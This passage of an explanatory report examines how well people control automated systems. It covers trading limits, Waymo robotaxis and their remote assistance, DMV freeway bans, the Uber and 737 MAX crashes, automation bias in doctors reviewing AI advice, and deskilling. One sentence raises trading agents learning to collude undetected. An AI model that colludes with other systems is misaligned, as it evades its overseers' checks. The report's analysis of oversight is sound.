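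International rules are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies but can't make binding rules, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. In the US, the rule that Knight broke applies to a broker's orders whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent generates them. The new model-risk guidance for US banks doesn't cover AI agents.

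There is a good case that automated trading remains governable. Orders must pass through brokers and exchanges, which can reject or pause them without understanding why a program sent them. Records let investigators reconstruct the Flash Crash second by second, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Trading firms also lose their own money when their programs fail, so they have a reason to keep the limits working, although that incentive wasn't enough at Knight.

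This case is strongest for sudden, large failures. Learned collusion might never exceed a limit or trigger a pause. Shopping agents could also make many small mistakes without any single payment looking unusual. If an agent wrongly spends £20 from each of 100,000 accounts, customers lose £2 million, but each bank may see only a few thousand ordinary-looking purchases.

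## How much control has transport handed over?

A driving mistake is easier to notice than an unwanted £20 purchase, but people have much less time to stop it. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres every second.

Driver assistance, which goes up to level 2 on the SAE scale, relies on a person to watch the road and correct the software. In a driverless taxi, at level 4, nobody in the car does this. Passengers of Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the US, can ask the car to pull over but may not touch the wheel. Many millions of cars now have driver assistance, while Waymo has about 4,500 of the more than 280 million vehicles in the US.

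### The driver who has to take over

The better driver-assistance software drives, the less the person has to do and the harder it is for them to keep paying attention. When the software fails, they may have only a few seconds to notice, work out what is wrong and take over.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds:

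- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between that, "other" and a bicycle. With each switch it discarded her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised the danger. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any response, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.
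- At 0.2 seconds, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down.
- Vasquez took the wheel just before the impact and braked just after it.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, so the car depended on Vasquez in an emergency. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

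It named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little about a predictable problem. Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one and rarely checked its video of them. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was a trained employee, but Tesla's customers do the same job in their own cars. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned one such customer, George McGee, who was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

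McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, but he testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee about two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

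McGee's mistake was common. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, studied 467 Autopilot crashes in an investigation it closed in 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings. Updated cars were still crashing, so NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the warnings were enough.

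### Pilots who hadn't been told

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that paying attention isn't always enough. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots raised the nose with switches on their controls, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after they let go. This happened more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down commands, but it didn't stop MCAS.

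The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used. Another crew had done this on the same plane the day before without knowing that MCAS existed. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, amid several other alarms. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to cut the power. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did so in March 2019, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel to raise the nose. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

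MCAS followed a fixed rule, like Knight Capital's trading program, but the crashes show that a crew can have a working off switch and legal authority over a plane without effectively controlling it.

### How Waymo drives without a driver

Waymo avoids the handover problem by never relying on a person to take over at speed. Instead, it limits where its cars drive. Tesla's software let McGee use Autopilot on a road that ended in a junction, but passengers can't book a Waymo trip outside the approved area.

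In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where and under what conditions the cars may drive, and a second agency regulates the passenger service. Waymo could at first drive only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose in the north, and mainly in the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In November 2025 the DMV added much larger areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. By November 2026 Waymo served 15 US metropolitan areas but had offered freeway trips in only five of them, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

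When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who might tell it which of two lanes is open. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a car remotely, and only once it has stopped. As of February 2026, the team had never done so on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

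Waymo (2026) disclosed that, as of 17 February, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any given time for its fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet has grown by about half since then, so the ratio may have changed.

Each worker has too many cars to watch them all continuously, so the system depends on the software to detect when a car needs help. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may not request help.

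The workers can also be wrong. Waymo says its cars can reject a bad suggestion, and six other companies gave similar assurances to Ed Markey, a Democratic senator who investigated remote assistance in 2026. Markey's office reported that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident "casts doubt on this claim". Markey also found that companies set their own limits on the delay between a car and its remote worker. At 40 mph, a car travels 9 metres during a half-second delay, which is one reason to have remote workers give advice instead of steering. Markey argues that driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup. That seems right, since nobody in a driverless car can correct a bad suggestion.

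### Who can stop the cars?

Waymo owns its whole fleet and can bar every car from a type of road without bringing any into a garage. Its internal Field Safety Committee makes such decisions. A federal recall of Waymo's cars usually means new software.

The California DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, which was then Waymo's main rival. The suspension followed a crash in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it.

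California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a narrower power for emergency officials. During a fire, for example, they can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These powers all cover groups of cars or whole areas, and none lets an official approve a single turn or lane change.

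### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crash count with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate, and most are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
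|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

The Waymo counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. They come from federally required reports, and for serious injuries Waymo also uses police records. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Because danger varies by neighbourhood, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most.

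People don't report every crash to the police, so for the injury comparison Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes with injuries go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious crashes.

The difference between three serious crashes and 58 is too large to be explained by chance alone. Three is a small count, so luck may have affected it, but even nine crashes, roughly the top of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three, would be about 85% fewer than 58.

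Waymo's result could still be partly due to its choice of comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day. The company did the analysis itself, although its methods have passed peer review and it publishes the data others need to repeat the work.

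Waymo also pools results from many software versions, which makes firm conclusions difficult, according to Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars have so far injured far fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about how safe the newest version is.

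They also don't show whether the cars are safe on freeways, because the human figures leave out freeway driving. And they count only crashes. If a Waymo car drives through a lane full of road workers and happens to miss them all, its crash rate falls slightly, because it has covered another mile without a crash.

### Closed lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways in six events on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had changed how its cars handled closures.

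On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. One passenger whose taxi had driven into a work zone got out after a company representative called the car, according to The Washington Times (2026).

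In June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and make the cars slow down near them. By 29 June every driverless car had it. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, while Sataua says freeway rides gradually returned in late July. Both may be right if the first trips carried no paying passengers.

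The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

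The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, according to a department email quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Some reports give the date as 17 November, when the ban became public. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that driverless freeway trips posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

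The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips across the country. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept its service running on ordinary streets. By the end of November it had also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. It had no final fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall on the same day covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had already corrected with new software.

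### Did oversight work?

In some respects, oversight clearly worked. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, so the DMV acted before anyone was hurt. It took away one permission and left the rest of the service running. This is an advantage of limited autonomy, since the limits can be tightened as well as loosened. Earlier in the year, Waymo had responded similarly to flooded roads by restricting where its cars could go while it worked on the software.

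Waymo had installed the June repair in every driverless car, but within months the cars were entering closed lanes again. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the update made these mistakes rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it. Seven cars in one area making the same kind of mistake on the same day is still a bad sign, because they all had the same software, and seven human drivers would be less likely to misread the same cones.

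Road workers had the least control. They hadn't chosen to ride in the cars, and they depended on cones and signs that the software sometimes failed to respond to. Remote workers also gave them little protection, at least before Waymo's June repair, which included changes to let remote workers do more once a car had entered a construction zone.

The November order also made the California DMV the judge of Waymo's next repair. Waymo had described its May restriction as voluntary, but to return to California's freeways it now has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision, and it does not control when Waymo resumes freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami or Austin.

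## Does a person who approves each decision really control it?

The California DMV can only judge Waymo's software as a whole, but a doctor in the first phase of Utah's pilot approves or refuses every renewal. How much control this gives the doctor depends largely on how often they notice that the machine is wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how designers of automatic systems considered operators in industrial control rooms unreliable, but left them the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Usually the operators had to watch the system and take over when it failed.

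Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

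Taking over is also hard because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running but has had less practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand might spend 15 to 30 minutes in the control room before a shift, getting a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such time, and Rafaela Vasquez had only a fifth of a second after the alarm in Uber's test car. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

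Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for people to monitor a machine that a company installed for making better decisions than they do. They have no sure way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

A doctor who approves prescriptions has some advantages over a plant operator, because the cases wait and each one requires an action. But nearly all the prescriptions are fine, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

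### What happens when the advice is wrong

Most experiments on automation bias in doctors test whether they accept wrong advice, not whether they overlook what the machine didn't flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each scan, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

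| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is alarming, but correct suggestions probably improved the radiologists' performance on the other scans, so part of the drop reflects the absence of that help rather than harm from wrong suggestions. The most experienced group included only five radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

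Language models can mislead doctors as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to use advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on each of those cases by about 28 points.

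The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts dropped a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice 29 times. By this measure, they would have done slightly better without the AI.

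*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But this method could easily miss an occasional doctor who deferred to a wrong suggestion.

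In finance, the best evidence concerns discrimination. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got advice from an AI built to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

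In an earlier account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2024) describes these professionals as largely ignoring the AI. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, which is difficult when seeing one application at a time. A loan officer who approves the AI's decision to refuse a woman a loan can't tell from her file whether it would have accepted a man with the same income.

### When review adds errors

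If a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong, an attentive reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 8. A reviewer who has grown used to approving and catches only 20% leaves 16. Both improve the result if they never reverse a correct decision. But there are 980 correct decisions, so even a small rate of wrong reversals can offset this improvement.

| Reviewer | Machine errors left | Correct decisions reversed | Total wrong |
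|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 60%, reverses no correct decisions | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Catches 60%, reverses 1% of correct decisions | 8 | About 10 | About 18 |
| Catches 20%, reverses no correct decisions | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Catches 20%, reverses 1% of correct decisions | 16 | About 10 | About 26 |

Let *p* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

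$$pc > (1-p)w$$

With 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, the attentive reviewer has to keep wrong reversals below about 1.2% of correct decisions, and the other reviewer below about 0.4%. If the machine improves to 2 errors in 1,000, even the attentive reviewer has to stay below 0.12%, or about one wrong reversal in 830 correct decisions. So a reviewer who was useful before an upgrade can be harmful after it, even if they are just as good at the job.

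But counting all errors equally can be misleading. If the machine's 20 errors are all missed cancers, and a wrong reversal means only that a healthy woman has another scan, most people would accept 20 extra scans to find 12 of the cancers. Review then makes sense even though total errors rise from 20 to 28.

Doctors do reject correct advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 difficult cases to 101 American radiologists, most of whom had advice from GPT-4. When the model gave a correct diagnosis with a correct step-by-step explanation, radiologists still gave a different diagnosis about 9% of the time. A reviewer who rejected the 980 correct decisions in the example at that rate would add about 88 errors, more than four times as many as the machine made. Radiologists would probably reject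 fewer routine decisions than difficult diagnoses, but GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists in the experiment.

Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion. Again, doctors using AI had no clear advantage over AI alone.

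These comparisons favour the AI in one respect, because a written case already contains the facts somebody thought relevant. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one who notices that a patient is confused or frightened. But the results seriously undermine the assumption that adding human approval necessarily makes a decision safer.

### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human approval can do harm even when reviewers never reverse a decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

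Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly accuses many families of fraud. When critics object, the office replies that an employee approves every accusation. If the employee must review 200 files before five o'clock and approves nearly all of them, the office has answered its critics without fixing the problem. Both the office and the company that sold the software can also blame the employee for the mistakes.

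Green's evidence from the public sector includes London police officers, who trusted face-recognition matches too much, and American judges, whose overrides of risk scores could make outcomes less fair. His claim about human ability doesn't hold for every job, since reviewers in some experiments catch many errors. But he is right that an agency shouldn't count approval as a safeguard until it has evidence that its reviewers can do the work. Legislators have continued to rely on human oversight, including in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

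In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in the reviewer's position a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", Elish writes in a passage quoted in the newspaper column *Moral crumple zones*. The column's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, and Vasquez in the Uber car.

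Vasquez only partly fits the description, because her inattention helped cause the crash. But prosecutors charged her and not Uber, and a person who is at fault can still take blame that belongs to the company.

Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that patients who help check an AI's advice may also share the blame for errors that neither they nor their doctors could have understood.

But removing all blame might make reviewers careless. RSNA's press release about the mammography experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), quotes Dratsch as saying that people who feel accountable for their decisions show less automation bias. A fair compromise would be to hold reviewers responsible for the errors they had the time and information to catch, and the company for the rest.

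### What makes reviewers better?

Experience seems to be the most reliable protection against wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 brain scan readings as normal when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 19 as normal both times. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 people, in which wrong advice swayed medical students more than experienced doctors.

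A short course on AI is a poor substitute for experience. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Giving experts more time may limit the harm from wrong advice without preventing it. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

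Explanations are less useful than they sound. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI. The researchers credit the explanations with helping radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures give this only limited support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time, about as often as they followed incorrect plain advice (30.6%). The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which may account for some of the improvement. The clearest lesson is to avoid ranked lists of diagnoses, because radiologists who got a list of five followed the model's first choice 80% of the time when it was wrong.

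The sources a model cites can also mislead the person checking its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with citations. This helped a lot overall, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 correct ones. But when the doctor was right and the model was wrong, those who thought none of the sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and doctors whom the model had already convinced may have judged its sources more generously.

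Warnings about particular answers are more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also learned how accurate the model was on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the benefit could be small (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method also relies on other models for part of the checking, so it would fail on mistakes that all of them make.

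It may also help if reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. According to Columbia DBMI, even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which early advice made doctors more accurate. Both can be true, since deferring to good advice raises accuracy. But if the purpose is to check the machine, deciding first helps by giving the hospital an independent opinion to compare with the machine's. It doesn't always prevent deference, because the dermatology doctors had all answered first and some still gave up correct answers.

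**Selective referral** means sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending decisions, considers human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases. In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose the machine refers the 100 most uncertain, and these contain 12 of its 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 12 and wrongly reverses 1% of the other 88 leaves about 14 wrong decisions across the 1,000. The same reviewer would leave about 18 after reading all 1,000, which is ten times as many cases to review. With referral, the reviewer also meets an error in about one case in eight instead of one in 50, which should make it easier to stay alert.

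The other 8 errors still go through unseen. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that AI systems often give no sign that they are failing, and can be very confident in a wrong answer. Referral works only as well as the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty, so somebody still has to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

Many organisations could measure how often their reviewers override the machine, but this figure means little by itself. If the machine gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer reverses 22, the reversals might correct 12 errors and overturn 10 correct decisions, leaving 18 wrong. They might also correct only 4 errors and overturn 18 correct decisions, leaving 34 wrong. An override rate near zero is a reason to investigate, but it could mean either that the reviewer has stopped reading or that the machine rarely makes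 mistakes.

A better measure is how reviewers handle cases with known answers. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. A bank could slip wrong recommendations into an analyst's queue and count how many the analyst catches, as long as it removes them before they affect a customer. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so the bank would have to keep the planted errors fairly rare and run the test long enough to collect a useful number.

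### When approval amounts to control

Even a careless reviewer limits a machine's speed. Knight Capital's faulty program made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. If an employee had been required to approve each trade, and had pressed the button every second without reading anything, the program would have made 2,700. The machine also has to stop when the reviewer goes home. This is a form of control, but it prevents only disasters that depend on speed or volume, and firms usually automate to avoid the delay a reviewer causes.

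To control each decision, reviewers need enough time to form their own view, some information that doesn't come from the machine, and the freedom to refuse approval without being punished for slowing things down. The organisation also needs evidence from planted errors or later outcomes that its reviewers prevent more harm than they cause, and it needs to test them again whenever the machine changes.

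Utah's pilot meets only some of these conditions. Its doctors can refuse any renewal in the first phase, but they mostly see only what the AI has collected.

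## Can people take a task back once a machine does it?

Utah could end Doctronic's pilot without much trouble, because in mid-2026 doctors were still approving every prescription renewal and ordinary clinics had never stopped handling their own. After ten years of automatic renewals, the state would still have the legal power to end the program, but doing so would be harder.

### What gets in the way

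Suppose a lender replaces 100 loan officers with software, and the cost of deciding an application falls from $300 to $50. Five years later, it discovers the software rejects too many good applicants and wants the loan officers back. Some have retired, and others haven't assessed an application for years. The lender has also redesigned its forms for the software and dropped the interview that loan officers relied on. Customers now expect an answer in two minutes. If the lender handles 50,000 applications a year, going back will cost an extra $12.5 million a year that its competitors don't have to pay.

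A regulator could deal with the competitors by requiring every lender to use loan officers. But that would worsen the shortage of loan officers, because all the lenders would be hiring at once.

Replacing lost staff takes longer in medicine. AI support in the Swedish mammogram trial reduced the number of readings by about 48,000, nearly ten years of work for a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year. A screening program that left posts empty as a result couldn't quickly return to double reading, because radiologists need years of specialist training after medical school.

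A profession can lose a skill even if nobody forgets it, because newcomers may never learn it. Medical educators call this failure to learn "never-skilling". If 10% of the people who can work unaided leave each year, and newcomers learn only with the machine, fewer than half of the original group will remain after seven years. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied a similar problem among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

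### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. This let them compare unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after.

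| | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), even though each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A lasting fall of that size would be serious, because a 2014 American study by Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations.

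But the study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out others. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found less.

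The bottom row of the table is another reason for doubt. When Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials in 2023, AI raised the detection rate from about 36% to 44%. In Poland, doctors using AI had a lower detection rate than they'd had without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or the workload had changed. A change in patients or workload would also account for part of the fall in unaided detection.

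The doctors weren't short of practice either, because they did nearly half of the later examinations without AI. If the software did cause the fall, it may have changed their habits. For example, they may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear on the screen. They might recover from that faster than from a forgotten skill. Three months of data from four centres can't settle the question. Researchers would have to choose at random which centres get the software, measure unaided detection at all of them, and measure it again some months after taking the software away.

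### What pilots forget

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the plane fairly well by hand, although they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

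Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent flying practice predicted their accuracy better than their total flight hours did.

The best-known accident of this kind is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The plane could still fly, but one of the pilots pulled its nose up until it stalled, and the crew never regained control. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have learned the skill, rather than losing it by relying on the autopilot.

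Office workers can also forget the reasoning behind a task. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that switched off software it had long used to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The staff discovered only then how much of the work they no longer understood. They were able to relearn it, but accountants can look things up while a client waits, unlike the crew of Flight 447, who had less than five minutes.

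### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several American services failed within a week. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) collected most of the explanations below, but the one for air traffic control comes from officials' later testimony.

| Service | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A software defect dating from July, which became a problem when traffic shifted to a gateway that was short of capacity |
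| Air traffic control | A faulty router installation that flooded the network |
| JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| Workday, which runs personnel and finance software | A problem in its disaster-recovery system that left live data inconsistent |
| National Security Agency (NSA) internal systems | Planned maintenance |

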